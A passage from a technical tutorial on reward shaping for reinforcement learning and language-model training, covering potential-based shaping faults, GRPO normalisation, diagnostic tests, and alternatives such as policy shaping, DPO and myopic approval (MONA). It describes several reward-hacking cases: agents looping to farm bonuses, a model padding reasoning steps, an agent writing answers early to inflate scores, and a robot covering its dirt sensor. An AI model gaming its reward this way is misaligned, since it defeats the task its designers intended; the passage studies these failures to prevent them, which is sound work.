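On average, the round trip from B to A and back now earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36. Repeating it forever is worth 1.89, while going to the goal is worth 0.9.

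If both moves had the same old share, the round trip would earn nothing, because the average rewards would correspond to an average potential. The agent prefers the loop once the shares differ by more than 19 percentage points.

The designer would see performance drop after each revision of the rankings and recover as old moves leave the memory. The agent's value estimates may also rise above the highest return possible in the task. To avoid this, the program can store only the task reward for each move and the states before and after it, then calculate the shaping reward when it draws the move from memory. Müller and Kudenko instead recompute every stored shaping reward each time they retrain the potential.

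The reward still changes with each revision. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to predict how much text a language model has left to write, and discusses using those predictions as potentials. It recommends training the predictor, then freezing it, because the standard guarantee doesn't apply directly if the potential changes along with the policy.

### Clipping, normalisation and neural networks

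Training programs often limit each reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that one large reward can't disrupt learning. If they do this after adding the shaping, they may reduce the potential added on entering a state by a different amount than the potential subtracted on leaving it.

**Example – Clipping that creates a loop**

Φ(C) is 3 and the shaping code uses the correct discount, but the program clips each reward to between −1 and 1. Entering C gives 2.7, which becomes 1. Leaving C for B gives −3, which becomes −1. Entering G from C gives 1 − 3 = −2, which also becomes −1.

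From B, going to the goal is now worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while shuttling between B and C forever is worth 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.53.

Potentials between 0 and 1 would prevent this, because no reward in the corridor would then reach the limits. Dropping only the negative shaping rewards would be worse, because the agent would collect 2.7 on every lap and never lose any of it.

Dividing all rewards by a fixed positive number is harmless, but subtracting their average isn't. Suppose the average reward early in training is −0.15 per move. Subtracting it adds 0.15 to the reward for every move, so never finishing is worth 1.5, while entering G from C is worth 1.15. A running average or scale causes a further problem, because the program may use one scale when the agent enters a state and another when it leaves. A designer who needs to rescale rewards should choose a fixed divisor before training and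 not subtract the average. When normalisation causes these problems, episodes usually get longer soon after someone turns it on.

Even if every reward is correct, a particular neural network may be unable to represent the shaped values. The theorem establishes only which policy is best under the shaped reward.

**Example – A network that confuses two cells**

A small network can't distinguish B from C, so it learns one estimate for moving right and one for moving left. In its data, 80% of moves right start in C, and 80% of moves left start in B.

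If it averages the correct optimal values, it estimates 0.98 for right and 0.745 for left, and the agent goes right. With Φ(C) = 3, both values in C fall by 3. The estimates become −1.42 for right and 0.145 for left, so the agent goes left.

A potential of 0.3 would have been small enough here. The designer can also give the network the information the potential uses, so that it can distinguish the two cells. Shaping that works in a small version with a table of values but not with the network is a sign of this fault.

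### From the bicycle to language models

Bahrpeyma recounts that Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their 1998 bicycle-riding agent for progress. They did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles and earned the reward again on each lap. In the corridor, the equivalent is keeping the positive shaping rewards and dropping the negative ones.

A language model that earns a reward for each step of its reasoning can do something similar by padding its answer.

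**Example – Twenty steps and a wrong answer**

A model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each step that a checker accepts. A correct solution in five steps earns 1.5. A wrong answer after 20 valid steps, most of which restate earlier ones, earns 2.

If the model is instead rewarded for the change in a progress score, a restated step earns 0.

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related exploit. Its agent answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The training program asks for an answer before and after the agent uses this tool, and scores each answer 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. In one version, the agent's extra reward was the sum of the two scores. The agent could raise both by writing its conclusion early in its reasoning, so that both answers copied it.

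Accuracy in this version rose fastest at first but ended below that of an agent trained on final answers alone. This version's outputs also stayed the longest of the three methods tested. To fix this, Feng and colleagues rewarded the difference between the scores, which an early answer doesn't increase. On five benchmarks, rewarding the difference gave an average accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 67.5% for the sum.

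Repetition alone doesn't prove that a step reward caused the problem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) includes proofs that a model wrote before and after it was trained with rewards for individual steps. In one pair, the proof from before that training ends with the same command nine times in a row, and the later proof doesn't.

Language models also write reward functions with faults of this kind. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards for agents in small grid worlds. The recurring faults were reward flooding, in which extra rewards pile up without the agent completing the task, and misunderstanding what the environment's data fields and actions stand for. In a task where the agent has to get past lava, success fell from 64% without shaping to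 38% with the model's first attempt, although results varied widely between runs.

They then let the model revise its function up to three times, using results from short training runs and warnings about likely faults. In a task with a key and a locked door, agents succeeded 97.6% of the time with the revised rewards and 2.3% without shaping. It is less clear that the warnings from the training runs caused the improvement. When the first prompt included the same instructions about common faults, none of six comparisons across three models and two tasks remained significant after correction for multiple testing. A designer should probably include those instructions in the first prompt, since doing so takes almost no effort.

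### Invariance claims for group-normalised training

Much recent work on language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the program gives each attempt an advantage:

(attempt's reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The division puts easy and hard prompts on a similar scale, but it can make a very small shaping reward dominate.

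**Example – Four failures and a tiny reward**

Four attempts all fail, with shaping totals of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Dividing the shaping rewards by 100 would leave these advantages unchanged.

A difference of 0.02 in shaping changes the advantage by 0.89 in the group of failures, but would change it by only 0.004 if the last two attempts had succeeded and earned 10 each.

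*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) showed how this can affect agents that use Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Many of the runs were in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. At each step, the agent predicted features of what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The extra reward was 0.1 times the change in this score. It could add at most 0.1 to an episode, compared with 10 for completing the task.

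All 11 runs that kept this reward and the usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Cutting the reward to a tenth made no difference. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents without the extra reward.

This evidence for the cause is fairly strong because the remedy changed only one factor, but it comes from one independent researcher and small models. No version of the reward, including the repaired one, measurably beat its comparison agent in ALFWorld or a simulated web shop. Wang also trained the model on correct predictions separately from the reward. This didn't harm the 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, but training on meaningless targets worked at least as well. With the largest model, two of three runs collapsed.

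Wang acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this reward, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions. The final potential isn't 0 either, so the score of the last prediction remains in the total.

Even a perfect potential has no effect in GRPO when γ is 1, the potential is fixed, and every final state has a potential of 0. All attempts start from the same prompt, so each one has a shaping total of −Φ(prompt), and subtracting the group mean removes this constant. If shaping does change the advantages of whole attempts, one of the theorem's conditions must not hold.

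Shaping can have an effect if each step gets its own advantage, based on all later rewards. The later shaping then adds up to −Φ of the text so far, which is the same for every possible next step, so on average it favours none of them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation still changes how much each prompt counts, and among failures it can enlarge the shaping terms into noise as large as a normal training signal. If the program uses only the immediate difference in potential as a step's advantage, it trains the model to raise the potential immediately, because later drops in potential no longer cancel earlier gains.

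*TACO*, a recent paper that cites the theorem, includes a proof with γ at 1 and a final potential of 0. However, Feng and colleagues train with a reward equal to the score after the tool call minus the score before it, and no last step subtracts the later score, as a final potential of 0 would require. They also switch this reward off when the difference is negative, and normalise it within the group. They concede that they have "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

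Leaving out these terms could let the agent gain by holding back a correct first answer. If two attempts both end with the correct answer, the one that was already correct before the tool call gets a difference of 0, and the one that was wrong gets 2. The results don't suggest that this did much damage, perhaps because the extra reward had a weight of only 0.15. The agent averaged 68.1% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best similar agent.

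In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that their shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under GRPO. They train a model to score the quality of reasoning and add its score to the reward for a correct answer. Their derivation sets the starting potential to 0 but keeps the bonus for the final response. The total is therefore a bonus for well-scored reasoning, which can change which response is best. This may be desirable, and they report gains of up to 3.9% from training with the score. But if the final potential were 0, the group comparison would cancel the bonus, and the gains would presumably disappear.

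Kim and Yun train models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language used to check mathematics. Every step of a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1. In an appendix, they show that these scores can be written as differences in potential by setting the potential to 0 at the end of a proof and working backwards.

This works for any list of rewards, so it provides no protection. The theorem requires a single potential for each state, but the starting state gets a potential of −2 from a successful two-step proof and 0.15 from a failed proof with one good step and one error. Kim and Yun state that they offer no formal guarantee of optimality. With 64 attempts per problem, their method solved 59.2% of the problems in one test set, compared with 57.9% for GRPO on final outcomes alone, and the two tied at 19% on another.

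*PGPO* (2026) restricts the guarantee to fixed potentials. It estimates its own potentials from each group's results and uses their one-step differences as an advantage signal, so it presents the theorem as inspiration for the method.

### Tests before training

The designer can start with a version of the task that is small enough to solve exactly. It should use the same shaping code as the real task and have at least two endings, a loop, and a time limit if the real task has one. The designer solves it with and without shaping and compares the best actions in every state.

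Comparing action values is stricter, because the shaped value minus the unshaped value should be −Φ(s) for every action in s. For example, with undiscounted differences and Φ(C) = 1, the best policy in the corridor doesn't change, but the value of going right in B is 0.1 too high. This test can't detect faults in things the small version lacks, such as the replay memory, the neural network or an unforeseen way for an episode to end. It also passes shaping that preserves the best policy but doesn't help learning.

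A second test uses loops. When an agent returns to its starting state after n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted shaping should equal:

(γⁿ − 1)Φ(start)

With γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 0 and Φ(C) = 3, the discounted shaping rewards should total −0.57 for a trip from C to B and back, and 0 for a trip from B to C and back. If the shaping reward is the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the totals are −0.3 and 0.3, so the test detects the fault even if the potential is too small to change the policy.

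The check has to discount the rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the net change around any loop as exactly zero, which is correct only if γ is 1. A designer who added up the rewards without discounting would get 3 − 3 = 0 for the faulty code and 2.7 − 3 = −0.3 for the correct code, and would reject the correct code.

The loop test is best run on the shaping rewards that reach the learner, after any clipping or normalisation, and on those in the replay memory. It can't detect a wrong final potential, because no loop passes through a final state. It also misses a wrong discount factor if the test uses the same wrong value. Loops are rare with language models, because each state contains all the earlier text. The designer can instead add up the shaping rewards over each whole attempt at a prompt and check that, with γ = 1, the total is always −Φ(prompt). The rewards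 in *TACO* and in Wang's experiments would fail this test.

The designer should also set some rankings aside before fitting the potentials, then check how many of them the fitted model predicts. Holding out whole states is safer than holding out individual pairs, because two pairs from the same ranking can imply a third. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model predicts 8 of 10 independent comparisons correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Held-out rankings can't reveal an error that all rankers share, and they don't test the shaping code. The trap with a potential of 2 would also go undetected, because nobody ranked it.

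### Tests during and after training

The most useful graph shows the return on the task reward alone next to the shaped return. In the trap example, the task return would be 0 while the shaped return rose to 1.62. Wang and colleagues turn this comparison into a warning rule that flags a reward function if the mean shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%.

The rule can give false alarms. With the distance-based potentials, an untrained agent in A gets 0.3 each time it bumps into the wall, so it soon triggers the warning even though the shaping is safe. Wang and colleagues also found that success-based warnings misfired in simulated running tasks, where the normal reward is frequent and there is no clear success.

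The task return can't show that the task reward itself is wrong, as in the flower bed example. If the return stays at 0, the designer can't tell whether the shaping is harmful or the agent hasn't found the goal yet. Short runs can also mislead, since Feng and colleagues' faulty version was ahead early in training and Wang's larger agents improved for a while before they collapsed.

The designer can then reverse some of the rankings on purpose and train again. If the guarantee holds, wrong rankings should slow the agent's learning without lowering its final task return. Müller and Kudenko's agents passed a test like this even when every label was wrong. An agent trained with the earlier penalties of 0.3 based on reversed rankings would fail it.

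However, random reversals are easier to overcome than many real errors. Rankers who share a wrong floor plan make mistakes that all point the same way, so the designer should also test reversing every ranking in one part of the task. If the agent doesn't recover, this test can't show whether the best policy has changed or the agent only needs more time. Solving a small version of the task can sometimes show which is true.

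Finally, the designer can switch the shaping off and continue training on the task reward. An agent whose policy was already optimal should keep that policy, but the switch can temporarily lower its performance.

**Example – A false alarm after switching off**

Φ(C) is 3, and the agent has learned the correct shaped values. In C, these are −2 for going right and −2.19 for going left. In B, they are 0.9 for going right and 0.729 for going left.

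The designer switches the shaping off. The next time the agent moves from B to C, it updates its estimate for going right in B towards 0.9 × −2 = −1.8. It may now prefer going left, although its earlier policy was optimal.

Adding Φ(s) to every estimate in state s at the switch prevents this. In C, the values become 1 and 0.81, which are correct for the task reward.

A second agent should continue with the shaping on for the same number of steps, since the first might improve just from training longer. If the policy stays the same after the shaping is removed, that doesn't prove the shaping was safe, because an agent that has stopped exploring may keep circling without the reward for it. None of the interventions Wang tried after a collapse restored the agents, and the only schedule that avoided a collapse removed the extra reward during the early period of improvement. The designer should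 therefore save copies of the agent throughout training and also run this test on an early copy.

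## Training the policy on rankings without shaping the reward

Most of the faults described in the previous section arise because a program turns a ranking into reward that the agent can collect. But a ranking already shows which actions to prefer in a particular state, so the program can use it to change the policy and leave the task reward alone.

Suppose a ranker prefers going right to going left in state B, and the program makes the agent go right whenever it is in B. The agent still gets a reward of 1 for entering G and no other reward. Moving back and forth between B and C earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to turn back in C, and the designer doesn't have to work out how large a bonus is safe.

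Wrong rankings can still do harm. If the program makes the agent go left in B, the agent never reaches G from A or B. The methods below differ mainly in how strongly the rankings control the policy and whether the agent can learn from its own experience to depart from them.

### Learning to rank actions from simulated runs

Preference-based approximate policy iteration trains a label ranker. This is a model that takes a description of a state and puts all the available actions in order. Training starts from a random policy and repeats these steps:

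- The program samples some states. In each one, it tries every action in a simulator and follows the current policy afterwards. These simulated runs are called roll-outs, and the program repeats them to average out chance.
- A statistical test checks each pair of actions. If one action did reliably better, the program records that pair.
- The program trains the label ranker on the recorded pairs. The label ranker contains a small model for every pair of actions, and the models vote on the order.
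- The new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state.

One round is enough in the corridor, because even if the agent moves at random afterwards, going right is worth more than going left in A (0.472 against 0.386), B (0.662 against 0.386) and C (1 against 0.472).

A simpler version trains a classifier to predict the best action, but it can use a state only if one action reliably beats all the others. Suppose two moves lead from B to C, one across the flower bed and one around it, and the task reward ignores flowers. Neither move beats the other, so the classifier learns nothing from B, while the label ranker still learns that both moves beat going left.

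The developers tested this difference on two standard control problems, Mountain Car and balancing a pole on a cart, dividing the range of forces into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions. With more actions, neighbouring forces have almost the same effect, so clear winners became rare. The classifier's best success rate fell, while the label ranker's stayed about the same. When they trained a label ranker only on pairs that included a clear winner, its success rate fell too, so the gain came from comparisons among the lower-ranked actions.

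They also found it more efficient to try every action in a state than to compare two at a time. Trying five actions gives up to ten pairs from five roll-outs, while comparing two actions gives one pair from two roll-outs.

The rankings in these tests came from numerical rewards, but a second case study, a simulation of chemotherapy, used no numerical rewards. The program chooses one of four doses each month for six months, and a higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. An earlier study had given a patient's death a reward of −60, a number that is hard to justify. The developers instead compared runs directly. A run in which the patient survives is preferred to one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one run is preferred only if it is better on both tumour size and toxicity. Otherwise, the program records no preference.

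On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than any fixed dose or random dosing. No random mixture of the fixed doses outperformed it on both tumour size and toxicity. The simulation shows that a policy can learn from comparisons that leave many pairs undecided, though it doesn't represent any specific cancer.

### Combining feedback with the agent's own estimates

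A designer who has a sound task reward and only a few rankings will want the agent to learn from both. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to do this without converting feedback into reward. A teacher labels the agent's actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is:

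C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label make Δ equal to 2 and give a probability of 0.94. If the state has only one optimal action, labels on the other actions matter too, and the probability for action a is proportional to:

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

With two actions, ranking right above left counts the same as one "right" label for going right.

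The agent also estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be the best. It keeps a probability distribution for each action value, draws many samples and counts how often each action comes out highest. The program multiplies the two results:

π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a)

Here π_R comes from the task reward and π_F from the feedback. In a state without feedback, π_F is the same for every action, so the agent relies on its own estimates.

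**Example – Outweighing a wrong ranking**

The ranker wrongly puts left above right in B, and C is 0.8, so π_F for going right is 0.2. An untrained agent has no evidence of its own, so it goes right 20% of the time. Once its experience gives going right a probability of 0.99, it goes right 96% of the time.

If three rankers make the same mistake, this falls to 61%. The formula treats their errors as independent, so it gives too much weight to an error they share.

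Griffith and colleagues tested the method in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. The scores below compare the total reward over 300 episodes with that of the same learner without feedback. A score of 0 means no gain, and a negative score means that the feedback did harm. (The paper's table appears to swap the settings for rare and unreliable feedback, so the rows here follow its text.)

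| Feedback | Policy shaping, Pac-Man | Reward shaping, Pac-Man | Policy shaping, Frogger | Reward shaping, Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| On 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| On 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| On every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |

Policy shaping did well when feedback was rare and did almost no harm when the feedback was barely better than chance. The reward-shaping agents got stuck in loops like the corridor agent with its bonus. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to keep the bonus at 1 because larger ones caused infinite loops. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost came near. Their reward shaping used raw bonuses, so these results aren't evidence against potential-based shaping.

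The designer still has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare.

The original formula is little use for a robot arm because the arm almost never returns to exactly the same state. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, trained a neural network to predict which actions are optimal in states without labels. Their program multiplies these predictions by the learner's probabilities and gradually reduces their influence, so that the network's errors matter less over time.

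Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm, again with a program as the teacher, and averaged the results over 100 random choices of settings. With perfect feedback, the area under the learning curve was 16% larger than without feedback. With 75% of labels correct, it was 4% larger, which was not statistically significant, and with 60% correct there was no clear difference. They gave the program the true accuracy of the labels, which a designer wouldn't know.

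It is also possible to change the policy after training. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2026), classifiers predict whether each action in a text game involves harm such as killing or deception. The program takes a weighted average of the classifiers' probabilities and the trained agent's:

π(a) = (1 − w) × π_agent(a) + w × π_classifier(a)

Averaging the agent's and classifier's probabilities restrains the agent less than multiplying them. Suppose an agent in B takes the shortcut across the flower bed with probability 0.9, and the classifier gives the shortcut a probability of 0.01. Multiplying and renormalizing gives the shortcut a probability of about 0.08, while averaging with w = 0.5 gives it about 0.46.

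In ten games, setting w to 0.5 lowered the agent's score for ethical violations from 162 to about 100, on a scale where a random player scores 100. However, its share of the available points fell from 29.7% to 15.6%. An agent penalized for harmful actions during training scored 106 for violations and earned 27.7% of the points. Mujtaba and colleagues achieved larger reductions in particular kinds of harm by setting w to 1, but the agent then earned no more points than a random player. An agent can learn another way to win only if the restriction applies during training.

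### Fitting the policy's probabilities to the rankings

The Dual-Feedback Actor of Khorasani and colleagues needs neither a separate reward model nor an estimate of C. It treats the policy's own probabilities as predictions of what the ranker will prefer. For a pair in which the ranker puts a⁺ above a⁻, the predicted probability of that order is:

π(a⁺ | s)^α ÷ (π(a⁺ | s)^α + π(a⁻ | s)^α)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the recorded pairs. The probability comes from a Bradley–Terry model in which each action's score is α times the logarithm of its probability under the policy. If the policy goes left or right in B with equal probability, the loss for "right above left" is 0.693. With α at 1, the loss falls to 0.105 once the policy goes right 90% of the time.

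The accompanying theorem relates this loss to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. The size of the bonus is λ times the policy's entropy. Khorasani and colleagues assume that:

- the ranker chooses between actions according to the Bradley–Terry model, with reliability β and with action values that include the entropy bonus
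- the program samples all pairs of actions equally often
- the policy has a separate probability for each action in each state, and none is 0.

The loss then has a single minimum, where π(a | s) is proportional to e^(βQ*(s, a) ÷ α). This policy is also the best one for SAC when λ equals α ÷ β.

The earlier ranker, with a β of 10, puts right first in B 85% of the time. With α at 1, the fitted policy also goes right 85% of the time, so it copies the ranker's mistakes, but with α at 0.25 it goes right 99.9% of the time. So the agent can be more reliable than the ranker if the ranker puts the better action first more than half the time.

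The theorem assumes many comparisons in the same state. If there is only one ranking in B, the loss keeps falling as the probability of going right approaches 1, however unreliable the ranker is. The theorem also doesn't cover states without rankings.

When a task reward is available, the program can generate its own preferences. It first estimates action values from the reward. It then takes a state from the agent's memory and compares the action the agent took there with the action the agent took in the most similar stored state. The action with the higher estimated value becomes the preferred one.

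All the preferences in the six control tasks were synthetic preferences of this kind. The Dual-Feedback Actor matched or beat SAC, with smoother learning curves. On a version of Mountain Car, Khorasani and colleagues found no settings that let SAC learn at all. They conclude that numerical rewards can be dropped once preferences match the optimal values. But the preferences came from values the program had learned from those rewards, so the experiment shows that the loss works well but doesn't show that rankings can supply the missing information.

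The other experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with random rewards, in which 40% of the agent's moves went in the opposite direction. The agent learned only from preferences between whole trajectories, not between actions. A program simulated 500 annotators and took a majority vote, which is right about 99% of the time even if each annotator is right only 55% of the time. The Dual-Feedback Actor learned faster than agents trained on a fitted reward model, even when the reward model had twice as much data, and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern with fewer annotators.

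DPO, which Xiong and colleagues used to train their search agents, has a similar loss. It measures the policy's probabilities relative to those of a frozen copy of the starting model, which limits how far training moves the policy.

*NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In each state, the model generates several short sequences of movements. A second model predicts the result of each sequence, and a program ranks the sequences by how close that result is to a goal image and how close the movements are to a human demonstration.

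On a real robot arm, the average success rate over 13 tasks rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. With rankings based only on the demonstrations, it rose to 57.7%. In a simulated task where the robot had to avoid obstacles, ranking only by closeness to the final goal lowered the success rate from 78.7% to 73.9%. Hung and colleagues think this happened because this ranking ignores the obstacles. DPO trained the policy directly on the ranking, with no task reward to correct the error.

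### Optimising approval one step at a time

Another way to avoid loops is to stop the agent from counting later reward. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent maximises the reward for its current action plus an overseer's approval of that action:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. *MONA* describes it as a kind of reward shaping, so this method does change the reward. But it belongs in this section because training sets γ to 0.

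Suppose the overseer gives an approval of 0.3 for going right in B. An agent in C now enters G, because it earns 1 for entering G and 0 for turning back, and the bonus it could collect later doesn't count.

But the agent also can't learn from a reward that is several moves away. In A, both actions earn 0 immediately, so without approval there it never learns to go right. The approval must also be large enough. If B has the side door worth 0.5, an approval of 0.3 for going right is too small, even though the overseer ranks going right first.

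*MONA* aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent prepares over several steps to obtain a reward that its designers didn't intend.

**Example – A covered sensor**

A cleaning robot can clean a room or cover its dirt sensor, and neither action gives it an immediate reward. On the next step, it receives a reward of 1 if it cleaned and 2 if it covered the sensor, because a covered sensor gives a perfect reading.

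With γ at 0.9, covering the sensor is worth 1.8 and cleaning is worth 0.9, so an ordinary agent learns to cover the sensor. A one-step agent ignores the later reward. It cleans if the overseer approves of cleaning more than of covering the sensor, even if the overseer doesn't know that covering it would raise the reward.

*MONA* acknowledges that the agent can still exploit a mistake in how the overseer judges a single action, but argues that this is easier to deal with than a harmful plan spread over many steps.

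Critics of training on approval object that the overseer has to predict where each action leads. An overseer who gives ordinary rewards can wait for the outcome, for example by rewarding the agent for an email only once a good reply arrives. To give approval, they have to judge the email as soon as the agent sends it, so if they predict its effects badly, the agent learns from a bad judgment.

They also argue that the overseer's judgement may reintroduce the incentive. An overseer who approves whatever seems likely to produce the best result may approve of gathering money or influence, because both are useful for almost any goal. Waiting for the outcome before giving approval makes this worse. If the overseer in the example sees the perfect sensor reading first, they may approve of the step that produced it.

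Defenders reply that small errors in a reward can make disastrous behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. A person watching a boat circle to collect points in a racing game would not approve of each turn, even if the score kept rising. Defenders also expect other AI systems to help overseers remain more capable than the agent. Both sides accept that one-step training doesn't guarantee that the agent reasons only one step ahead.

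The covered sensor case suggests that both sides are partly right. One-step approval helps when a harmful plan needs a step that the overseer has no reason to approve. It doesn't help if every step looks sensible, and it may perform badly if good plans contain steps that only the agent understands.

### How these methods compare with shaping

The table compares the methods in this section with potential-based shaping.

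| Method | Unranked states | Wrong rankings | Task reward | Can the agent surpass the ranker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The agent learns from the task reward | They slow learning | Required | Yes |
| Policy iteration with a label ranker | The label ranker predicts an order | They enter the policy, but new roll-outs can correct them | Optional, if a program can compare runs | Yes, if roll-outs supply the rankings |
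| Policy shaping | The agent uses its own estimates, and the deep version adds predicted feedback | The agent can outweigh them with experience | Required | Yes |
| Dual-Feedback Actor | The policy network generalises, or the program generates preferences from the task reward | They enter the policy | Optional | In consistency; in knowledge only with a task reward |
| One-step approval | The agent considers only the immediate reward | The agent follows them unless the immediate reward is larger | Only the immediate part counts | Not in foresight |

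If the task reward is sound, policy shaping is the closest alternative to potential-based shaping. It doesn't require potentials, but it has no comparable guarantee and needs a reasonable estimate of C.

If the task reward is flawed, it is a weakness that experience can outweigh the rankings. In the flower bed example, π_R for the shortcut from B approaches 1 as the agent gathers experience, so a fixed number of rankings against the shortcut has less and less effect. An agent trained only on the rankings would keep off the flowers in B, and nobody would have to calculate a penalty. But an agent that starts in A would still need a ranking there, or a network that generalizes the ranking from B to A.
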